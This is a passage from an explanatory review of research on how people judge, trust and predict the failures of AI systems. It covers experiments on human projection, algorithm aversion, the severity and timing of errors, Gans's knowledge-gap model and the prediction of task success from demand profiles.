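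For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and produced its example answers as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box" without human features. The instructions described Morgan in the active voice and the black box in the passive. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to make people less likely to assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the AI.

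With Morgan, the human-like version, 34% of participants gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. 55% chose the best arrangement with Morgan, and 73% did with the black box. So even with Morgan, most people made a choice that full projection rules out. The theory describes either a minority of participants in this experiment or a tendency that most of them overcame after 60 results.

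Giving the AI every problem was also a fairly small mistake. On the final 20 problems, it would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best arrangement and 10.1 for giving the AI none. The researchers had chosen success rates that made over-use likely, so the experiment provides little evidence about the more damaging error of rejecting a useful system.

The plain presentation lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could have reduced full adoption without any change in projection. But when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for participants' initial expectations, the difference in full adoption between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. Participants' beliefs also support their explanation. People who expected Morgan to do well on easy problems tended to expect it to do well on hard ones too, while among people who had used the black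 box, the two expectations were unrelated by the end of the experiment.

The evidence that a plain presentation leads to better decisions is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best arrangement was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. They therefore labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and recruited the 117 people whose results appear above. The improvement from 55% to 73% comes only from this smaller sample and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The two versions also differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The words "black box" may have led people to expect odd behaviour.

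Morgan was presented in a similar way to commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earlier research found that human-like features make people trust machines more. Dreyfuss and Raux add that the same features may make people worse at predicting where the machine will fail.

### A parenting chatbot's wrong answers

People may also assume that an AI treats questions as similar when they would. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares each question with a set of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. Staff have checked the answers, so when Dewey is wrong, it has usually given sound advice on a different question.

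A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake, which Dreyfuss and Raux call more reasonable. They measured reasonableness by asking parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

After labelling about 2,200 real conversations, the researchers selected five pairs. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much more reasonable. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Of these participants, 451 saw the more reasonable useless answers and the other 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

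Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after the failures, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the unreasonable answers. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. These percentages represent about 15 and 6 people, so they are much less certain than the results for the links.

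The participants were all judging the same chatbot, so the difference between the groups cannot reflect a difference in its accuracy. They may have penalised the safer kind of error, since a parent can see at once that advice on baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats, whereas a near miss may be harder to spot. Projection could explain their reaction, but a bizarre answer might also put people off because it is irritating or makes the website look careless. The participants had watched other people's conversations and might have reacted differently to answers to their own questions.

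### Projecting human preferences

People may also assume that an AI making decisions on someone's behalf will want what people want. He and colleagues, whose model showed how a better-aligned AI could leave its users worse off, tested this in an experiment. Participants made choices involving financial risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

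In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also leaned towards what the participant had chosen personally, which He and colleagues call self-projection. Their model combines the two tendencies. If *a* is the user's own choice, *m* the average human choice and *y* the AI's choice, the user predicts

ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m* + *r*(*y* − *m*).

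The weight ρ measures how much users project themselves onto the AI, and *r* is the share of the gap between the AI and the average person that users anticipate. Suppose the average person would invest $50, a cautious user $30 and the AI $90. If ρ is one half and *r* is one quarter, the user expects the AI to invest $50, which is $40 too low.

A newer AI that chose more like the average person would reduce the first error. Self-projection could persist, because users with different preferences would still expect different choices from the same system. Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as much as onto GPT-4o, but they predicted other people's choices more accurately.

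### Errors on easy tasks that did not lower bids

Human projection seems to imply that failures on easy tasks should reduce people's confidence in a system the most. Anthis and colleagues expected this in their diagram experiment at Microsoft Research but did not find it. They varied how many of ten diagrams the AI tool failed on, and which ones, before the 577 participants bid to use it. For some participants, the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, which began with three boxes in a row. For others, it failed on the most complex, which had up to seven boxes and a fork.

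Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.161), and it did not grow when the tool made several errors instead of one.

Difficulty may still have an effect. The researchers had planned for a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, which is nearly as large as the 6-cent drop caused by four extra errors. The experiment could well have missed an effect half the size of that drop.

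In a questionnaire, however, people became less convinced that AI would be useful to them after seeing easy errors than after seeing hard ones. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036), but would not be at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Five easy errors also lowered bids more than five hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and corrected for its dozens of comparisons, but the finding still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

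The tasks also differ. The share of people who got a mathematics problem wrong ranged from zero to more than 90%, while even the hardest diagram had only a few boxes and arrows, so people may have seen little difference between failing the easy diagrams and failing the hard ones. Bidders also had to consider their own skill at writing prompts, while the parents only had to choose between two free links. A ten-point difference was also easy to detect with about 450 parents in each of two groups.

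The diagram experiment is also a weak test of the ability model because each participant saw a fixed number of errors, so those who saw the tool fail easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. For someone who projects human difficulty, the easy failures lower the tool's apparent ability, but the hard successes raise it. With the earlier figures for pupils, a pupil who fails an easy problem and solves a hard one has a 38% chance of being strong, compared with 35% for a pupil who does the reverse. In the Rasch model the two results cancel exactly, because only the number of problems solved affects the estimate of ability. Even if participants fully projected human difficulty onto the tool, their average bids could therefore differ little or not at all, which is what Anthis and colleagues found. The mathematics experiment avoided this problem because participants learned only one result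 before revising their estimates.

Anthis and colleagues expected easy errors to do more harm for a different reason. They thought such errors would make the tool seem less predictable, so people who dislike risk would bid less. Their result is evidence against this idea, at least for errors with an obvious pattern. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, with the errors at one end, so participants in either condition could see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues propose that people can accept unusual strengths and weaknesses if the pattern is clear. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people know when to use one. The same idea could explain the parents' reaction to Dewey, since two baffling answers gave them no clear idea of when it would fail again.

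The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, so bids for individual diagrams could help separate these explanations. If participants had learned the tool's actual pattern, those who saw it fail on easy diagrams should have bid relatively more for hard ones than the other group did. If they had judged the tool entirely by what humans find hard, bids should have fallen with difficulty in much the same way in both groups. The comparison must be between groups because anyone might bid less for a diagram that needs a longer prompt. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this without a new experiment.

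A new experiment could also show each participant a single success or failure, as the mathematics experiment did, and measure bids instead of stated beliefs. Anthis and colleagues suggest making the pattern of errors harder to see, for instance by linking errors to unusual characters in the labels or scattering them at random. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. That result would mean that users react mainly to not knowing where a system fails, rather than to its failures on tasks people find easy.

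## The view that visible failures lower trust too far

A user who cannot tell where a system will fail next may stop using it altogether, even for work it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, argue that people give up on machines more readily than on other people. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow detour will usually excuse the mistake, but may stop trusting a GPS device that makes the same one. Their experiments used simple statistical models and predate today's chatbots, but most later work on how people react to AI errors builds on them.

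### Giving up the better forecaster

In the first experiment, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played the part of admissions officers for an MBA programme. They predicted real past students' percentile for performance among their classmates from eight facts about each student, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

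The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups practiced on 15 students and learned the true result after each one. One of these groups saw only the model's predictions, another made only their own, and the third did both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

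The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the students' results than the participants' own did (0.53 versus 0.16), and betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on themselves.

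The result held when the model was more accurate than people by a much wider margin. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Their average error was nearly twice the model's, but seeing the model's forecasts still made them less likely to choose it. The effect appeared again in another experiment, where 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so attachment to one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

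Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts had good evidence that the model was better. Across all five experiments, 610 of these 741 participants (82%) saw it make smaller errors on average than the human. Four of the experiments had a comparison group that had not seen the model's forecasts. In three of these, even participants who had seen the model outperform the human were significantly less likely to choose it than the comparison group was. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.111).

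In these experiments, every group would have earned more on average by betting on the model, which gives a clear benchmark for the final choice. But a bad bet does not prove that someone's opinion of the model fell too far, because they may have judged the model correctly and overrated themselves.

### How far one failure should lower trust

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system is good, meaning that it gets 99% of tasks right, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is poor and gets only 70% right. The first task fails. A good system fails one task in a hundred and a poor one fails thirty, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that the system is good becomes

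(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 0.23.

If the first task had succeeded, the probability would have risen only to about 93%. The user's expected success rate on the next task starts at 96%. It falls to 77% after a failure but rises by less than one percentage point after a success. It takes about ten successes in a row to undo the one failure. A large drop in trust after a single mistake can therefore be correct. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to change beliefs more often than right ones, and this can be correct for the same reason.

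How far trust should fall after a failure depends on what the user expected. If a good system gets 90% of tasks right instead of 99%, a failure lowers the probability that it is good only from 90% to 75%. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect and a colleague to slip now and then should react more strongly to the machine's mistake. So reacting more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's doesn't by itself prove prejudice against machines. To show over-reaction, researchers need a benchmark, such as the system's actual success rate or the money a user loses by abandoning it.

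Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how accurate the model's forecasts and their own would be. The table compares estimates from people who had seen no forecasts with estimates from people who had seen forecasts only from the forecaster they were rating. The student figures come from the first experiment and the state figures from the larger airline experiment.

| Estimate | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen this forecaster | Actual |
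|---|---|---|---|
| Model's student predictions within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Own student predictions within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

After watching the model make mistakes, people lowered their estimates of how often it would be right or nearly right, but those estimates were still well above the truth. They also halved their estimates of how many ranks the model would get exactly right, and did the same for themselves, so by this measure they learned about as much from their own errors as from the model's. Confidence in the model, however, fell significantly in all four experiments that tested this, while confidence in the human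 fell significantly in only one.

The estimates of average error suggest some over-reaction. Participants who had watched both forecasters expected the model to miss by 6.5 ranks, although it missed by 4.3. But they expected their own forecasts to miss by 8.3, so on average they still believed the model was better.

Much of the mistake therefore seems to arise when people go from judging the model to choosing whether to use it. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, but only 55% did if they had. Across the experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model's results.

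One possible defence is that people can improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would be a reason to overlook a human's early errors. But the admissions officers got no feedback on the ten students that counted, and the airline forecasters made only one paid forecast, so they had little chance to improve. A wish for control may also matter. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

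### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people favored advice from algorithms when they hadn't seen any record of mistakes, although the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests a general dislike of algorithms. They had 202 people estimate a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average of those estimates.

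The researchers measured weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

When people estimated a weight, they moved on average 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. This percentage is called the weight on advice. For example, someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and moves to 152 has a weight on advice of 45%. The difference also appeared when participants forecast songs' chart positions (37% compared with 21%) and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (38% compared with 26%). When 52 people could choose their adviser for the weight task, 39 chose the algorithm over another participant.

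Specialists did not expect this finding. The researchers described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict its results. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice.

The two sets of results are compatible, because people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The choice also differed, because in most of the earlier experiments people had to give up their own judgment to use the model, whereas the photograph experiment compared two outside advisers. People typically discount anyone's advice, moving only 30–35% of the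 way towards another person's estimate.

Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. These professionals had not recently seen the algorithm fail, so low reliance on AI is not always a reaction to its errors.

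Giving equal weight to one's own estimate and to that of a single randomly chosen person generally improves accuracy. In the photograph experiment, the advice was the average of 415 estimates and only a pound off the correct answer, so participants should have given it more than 50% weight. Those who thought it came from an algorithm relied on it more than those who thought it came from other people, but they still moved less than halfway toward it. They relied on the algorithm too little even though they had never seen it make a mistake.

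Learning that a system performs well can affect people differently from watching it make individual errors. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that other researchers had taken to show that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when its record was better. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

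### Distrust that spreads to other systems

One system's failure can also lower people's trust in other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied this in government, where a system in Arkansas wrongly cut or ended disabled people's hours of care and one in Michigan falsely accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total, people generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person.

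Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a familiar tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. In a survey, 300 people rated on a seven-point scale how far various algorithms and human officials belonged to the same group as themselves. The algorithms averaged 1.9 and the officials 5.3. If people see all algorithms as alike, they will take a fault in one as a sign that the others share it.

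This reaction can have consequences even where people cannot choose between a human and a machine. Unemployed people, for example, usually cannot choose how their benefit claims are processed, but they can decide not to apply. Longoni and colleagues argue that news of a faulty system may discourage people from using public services and reduce their trust in government.

Whether people generalise too far depends on how similar the systems really are. In the earlier example, one failure lowered the probability that a system was good from 90% to 23%. Suppose there is a probability *c* that a second system is the same program under another name, and that otherwise its quality has nothing to do with the first system's. The probability that the second system is good should then become

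*c* × 23% + (1 − *c*) × 90%.

This is 83% if *c* is 10%, and 57% if *c* is 50%. So when one chatbot fails, a user should lose a good deal of confidence in another that probably runs on the same model, but hardly any in an unrelated system. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or buy them from different suppliers.

People generalise more from the failures of government algorithms than from those of officials. Generalising so widely from algorithms may seem unwarranted, but this comparison doesn't measure how far people overdo it. They could also be generalising too little from officials, who may share the same training and follow the same flawed rules. To measure the error, researchers would need to know how often one agency's system fails in the same way as another's.

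People may also blame an algorithm less while expecting it to fail again. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a Journal of Marketing press release about research on algorithm errors that harm a brand, reports that consumers were more forgiving when an algorithm failed than when a human did. Longoni and colleagues explain that people hold algorithms less responsible for the harm. That judgment is separate from whether people expect the algorithm to be reliable.

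### The severity and timing of errors

The examples so far treat every failure alike, but a user may care more about what went wrong and when. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested both in September 2024 with 364 people recruited online. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. They saw a simulated AI classify 14 images and learned after each one whether the classification was correct.

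Most participants saw the AI make one mistake, either on the first image, on the last, or at a random point. The rest saw none. Every mistake was a false alarm, in which the AI labelled something harmless as dangerous. The mistakes were classed as severe or minor based on an earlier survey of 117 people. Participants then rated their agreement with 12 statements about trust from 1 to 5. The averages across both settings were as follows:

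| Assigned severity | No error | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, while minor errors made almost no difference whenever they came. Neither of the two no-error groups saw a mistake, so the 0.14 gap between them is probably chance and gives a rough idea of how much the averages can vary. The drop from 3.40 to 2.72 is far larger. When the researchers left out the no-error groups, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that a severe error lowered trust more when it came late was weaker (p = 0.08).

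Freel and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that people were less forgiving in the military setting than on social media. Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points on social media. Only the military drop was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but this doesn't show that the two drops differ. The direct test found no sign that the combined effect of severity and timing depended on the setting (p = 0.58). With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

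The effect of timing is hard to justify if the AI's accuracy is constant. A user who starts with the 90% prior from the earlier example should be about 96% sure that the system is good after 13 successes and one failure, whatever their order. Users should give a late error more weight only if the system may have changed, such as after an update, or if the later images are harder. Freel and colleagues suggest that participants gave too much weight to recent events, and that a late error left no time for correct answers to restore their trust. They warn that a developer could exploit this by arranging for a session to end with correct answers.

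The severity of a failure is a better reason to lower trust. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Someone who learns that a system's mistakes could kill people should demand a higher success rate before relying on it, even if their estimate of its success rate has not changed. Some of the 12 statements were about whether using the AI was risky or required caution, so agreement with them should rise after a severe error. The ratings combine the chance of failure with the harm it would do, so they have no correct value, and the experiment cannot show that trust fell too far.

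In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid money for the tool, so their bids can be compared with what it was worth. Seeing four extra failures lowered bids by much less than it should have. However, even participants who had seen exactly one failure bid well below the tool's worth. Because every participant had seen at least one failure, the experiment cannot show whether that single failure lowered their bids or whether they would have bid just as little without it.

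## The view that averages hide where a system fails

A user could avoid every error of judgment described so far and still rely on an AI system in the wrong places. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models a user who reasons correctly but knows only how good the system is overall. This user needs a way to see where the system is weak, because more careful reasoning can't supply that information.

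### Knowledge points and gaps

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. Suppose each task is to give the exchange rate between two currencies on some past date. Rates drift unpredictably, so the rate on 3 March is a good guide to the rate on 4 March but a poor guide to the rate in July. Gans assumes that answers behave like this along the whole line, following a Brownian motion, in which the difference between the answers at two points is random, with a variance equal to the distance between them.

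The system knows the correct answer only at scattered places, which Gans calls knowledge points. In the example, these are the dates whose rates it has learned. For any date in between, its best estimate lies on the straight line joining the nearest known rates on either side. If the gap between two knowledge points has length *X*, and the task lies at distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error of the estimate is

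*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

The error is zero at the ends of the gap and rises to *X*/4 in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is *X*/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

The same error can matter a lot to one user and very little to another. Gans sets the value of using the system on a task at

1 − error/*q*,

and the value of doing without it at zero. The stakes parameter *q* is the error at which using the system is no better than doing without it. Despite its name, *q* is high when the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. Someone wondering what an old holiday cost has a high *q*, and an accountant preparing a tax return has a low one.

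A user who cannot see the gaps must make one decision for all tasks, which Gans calls blind adoption. This user should adopt the system if its average error is no greater than *q*, but there is more than one way to calculate that average.

### Why users land in the long gaps

Let λ be the number of knowledge points per unit of length, so the average gap is 1/λ long. An evaluator who measured the average error in each gap and weighted every gap equally would get 1/(6λ).

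However, users encounter longer gaps more often. If their tasks are spread evenly along the line, a gap that is twice as long contains twice as many tasks. Similarly, more bus passengers arrive during long intervals between buses than during short ones, so they wait longer on average than if the buses were evenly spaced. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

The average length of the gap around a randomly chosen task is the average of *X*² divided by the average of *X*. Gans assumes that the knowledge points are scattered at random, as a Poisson process. The average of *X*² is then 2/λ², so the gap around a typical task has an average length of 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. Dividing by six gives the mean error that users experience:

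1/(3λ).

Blind users should therefore adopt the system only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). If *q* is between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ), a blind user who relied on the equal-weight figure would adopt a system that leaves them worse off on average.

The two averages differ by a factor of two because randomly scattered points leave gaps of very uneven length. For any pattern of gaps, the experienced error is 1 + CV² times the equal-weight average, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. CV is 1 for random scattering and 0 for perfectly even spacing, where the two averages are equal.

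### A bridge with two spans

Gans illustrates the problem with a bridge whose pylons represent the knowledge points. Spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, and the longer ones sag more. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average span a person experiences while crossing is 6.8 metres.

Suppose that *q* is 1. The experienced average error is 1.13, so a blind user who adopted the system would lose 0.13 per task and should refuse it. Giving both spans equal weight wrongly favors adoption. The average error on a span is one sixth of its length, so the equally weighted average is 0.83, which is less than 1.

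A user who can see the spans does better by using the system only on the short ones. The average error there is 0.33, so the average gain is 0.67 per task. A fifth of all tasks fall on short spans, so the gain averaged over all tasks is 0.13. A user who knew the error at every point would also use the system on long spans within about 1.2 metres of the pylons at each end, where it is safe, and would gain 0.24 per task.

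Like the clerk with the patchy invoice reader, the blind user is right about the average but lacks resolution, the ability to tell good cases from bad. In Gans's model, resolution helps most when the average is discouraging. If knowledge points are scattered at random and *q* is exactly 1/(3λ), a blind user gains nothing from the system. A user who can see the error on each task would use the system for about 60% of tasks and gain roughly a third as much as they would from a flawless one.

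Resolution also helps users decide when to use the slower reasoning mode that many AI systems offer. Gans models this mode as an extra, imperfect estimate of the answer. If the estimate has an error of 0.5 and costs 0.3 per task, it raises the value of using the system from −1 to 0.3 in the middle of a long span. In the middle of a short span, the answer is already good enough that the improvement is worth less than its cost, and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A user who cannot tell long spans from short ones has to use the slower mode on every task or on none.

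### Why more knowledge leaves the unevenness unchanged

Gans treats a larger or better-trained system as one with more knowledge points. Doubling their density on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the experienced error to 0.57, so a blind user should now adopt the system. Yet 80% of the crossing is still on long spans, and the experienced error is still 1.36 times the equal-weight average. If the points are scattered randomly, the ratio is two at any density. Gans suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

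The result concerns relative unevenness, and users may care more about absolute errors. In the model, adding knowledge points never increases the error on any task. After the doubling, the largest error on the bridge is exactly 1, in the middle of a long span, so when *q* is 1, using the system is never worse than doing without it. The blind user then does as well as one who sees every span. Constant relative unevenness is a problem only when the user's stakes are high enough for the remaining gaps to matter.

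The unevenness also stays constant only because Gans assumes that new knowledge points are spread in the same way as the old ones. But developers can aim for the worst gaps, for instance by collecting data on subjects where the system often fails. Suppose a developer can add one pylon to a stretch of bridge with one short and one long span. Placing it in the middle of the long span would reduce the experienced error from 1.13 to 0.60, while placing it in the middle of the short span would reduce the error only to 1.10. The equal-weight average would fall to 0.56 in both cases, so a developer who is judged by that average has no reason to choose the long span.

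### What the inspection paradox depends on

The paradox disappears if the benchmark samples tasks the way users meet them. A tester who picked random points along the bridge would land on long spans 80% of the time and report an average error of 1.13. Gans recommends sampling this way or correcting the equal-weight figure for the irregularity of the gaps. So the inspection paradox is an argument against badly weighted averages, and the blind user would make the right decision with a well-weighted one.

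Real benchmarks could understate or overstate the error that users experience, and which they do is an empirical question. Gans argues that benchmarks often give each subject similar weight or favour subjects that the system knows well. But the experienced error of 1/(3λ) assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People ask more often about popular subjects, which probably also appear more often in an LLM's training data. If 80% of the traffic on the bridge used the short spans, the experienced error would be 0.53, and the equal-weight figure of 0.83 would be too high. Some benchmarks also consist of questions chosen because they are hard, which could make them overstate the error too.

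A single benchmark could not match every user's mix of tasks, because the mixes differ and users change them as they learn what a system can do.

The other half of Gans's argument is that even the correct average of 1.13 leads the blind user to reject a system that could have been worth 0.24 per task. Reweighting the benchmark cannot recover that value, because the average does not show where the errors occur.

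Gans's conclusions come from theorems about an idealised line of tasks, and nobody can count the knowledge points of a real LLM. In the model, λ stands for everything that makes a system reliable on some tasks, including its training data, memorised examples and documents it can look up. Gans uses a single dimension to keep the mathematics simple. Users would still land disproportionately in the larger gaps if tasks varied in many dimensions, as Gans shows, but the exact factor of two is specific to the one-dimensional model.

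### When an average is the right guide

Averages work well when individual losses are small and add up over many uses. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to translate 10,000 product descriptions. Each correct translation saves $2, and each wrong one costs $10 to fix. If 95% are correct, the shop can expect to gain $1.40 per description, or $14,000 in total. If the errors are independent, the total will very likely be within about $500 of that figure. The shop should use the system as long as it gets fewer than one in six descriptions wrong.

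This total doesn't depend on where the errors are. Even if every error were in a description of shoes, the shop would still gain $14,000, as long as shoes made up the same share of its stock as they did of the test. If the shop knew about the problem, it could leave the shoes to a human translator and gain $19,000 from the rest. Knowing where the system fails is therefore worth at most $5,000 here, and finding out could easily cost more than that.

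The calculation fails if one bad translation could bankrupt the shop, for example by leaving out an allergy warning. Many small gains cannot make up for a loss of that size, and a test with few such cases would give a poor estimate of how often they will happen. An average may also be a fair guide for the organisation that adopts a system but a poor one for some of the people who work there, such as the import clerk with the patchy invoice reader.

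### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict which tasks an LLM will fail before it attempts them. In the supplement to the *Nature* version (2026), they explain that average accuracy was enough when developers trained each model for one task and tested it on data similar to what it would encounter in use. They describe each question by what it demands and each LLM by how well it handles those demands, because no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a general-purpose LLM.

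The researchers first score the question on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a question might ask where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were out. It might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers also record how hard the answer is to guess. Together these scores make up the question's demand profile.

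GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level and three examples of it. On a sample of questions, its scores agreed well with those that five people had settled on together, averaging 0.86 where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then run an LLM on the questions and work out its ability on each scale. For each level of a scale, they take the questions at that level whose demands on the other scales are no higher, and calculate the share that the LLM gets right. They fit a curve through these shares and define ability as the level at which the LLM has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

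Unlike an average score, the ability score barely depends on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times in the test would have lowered this average to below 40%. Llama's ability score would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would have been the same.

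Comparing the two profiles can explain a failure. If a question requires level 4 logical reasoning and the LLM's ability is only level 2, the LLM will probably fail however much it knows about the subject. The researchers estimate the probability of success from the demands using a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. They train a separate forest on each LLM's right and wrong answers, so the forest can learn which demands matter most for that LLM.

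They tested these forests on 15 LLMs under three conditions. In the easiest, the forest was trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the next, it was trained on no questions from the task being tested, and in the hardest, on none from the whole benchmark. For comparison, they also made predictions from the wording of the questions, using either a fine-tuned Llama or word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the average AUC for telling the questions an LLM gets right from those it gets wrong, with more accurate LLMs weighted more heavily.

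| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand profile | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| LLM's average score alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An average score is no better than guessing at predicting which questions a system will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success. Demand profiles do much better, and they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material than the two methods based on wording. Their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned Llama was off by 12.

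This need not conflict with the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which human difficulty explained almost nothing about ChatGPT's failures. Dreyfuss and Raux used a single measure of difficulty on school mathematics, whereas Zhou and colleagues separate many kinds of difficulty, include questions ranging from everyday facts to olympiad mathematics, and weight each demand according to each LLM's record. Some of their accuracy also comes from features that have little to do with ability, such as whether a question is multiple choice.

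The predictions are still not accurate enough for work that requires near-certainty. Suppose a system gets 90% of its answers right, and an office checks the 20% of answers predicted least likely to be right. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 would let the office catch about half of the errors. The error rate among the unchecked answers would fall from 10% to about 6%, whereas checking a random 20% would leave it at 10%. That would help the translation shop, but not someone who needs 99% of the unchecked answers to be right.

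The predictions also lost more accuracy for the strongest LLMs. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough to make the best systems fail, as o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. They expect harder and more varied questions to improve the predictions. The LLMs in this version of the study all date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks are written benchmark questions, so the results may not apply to AI agents doing long tasks.

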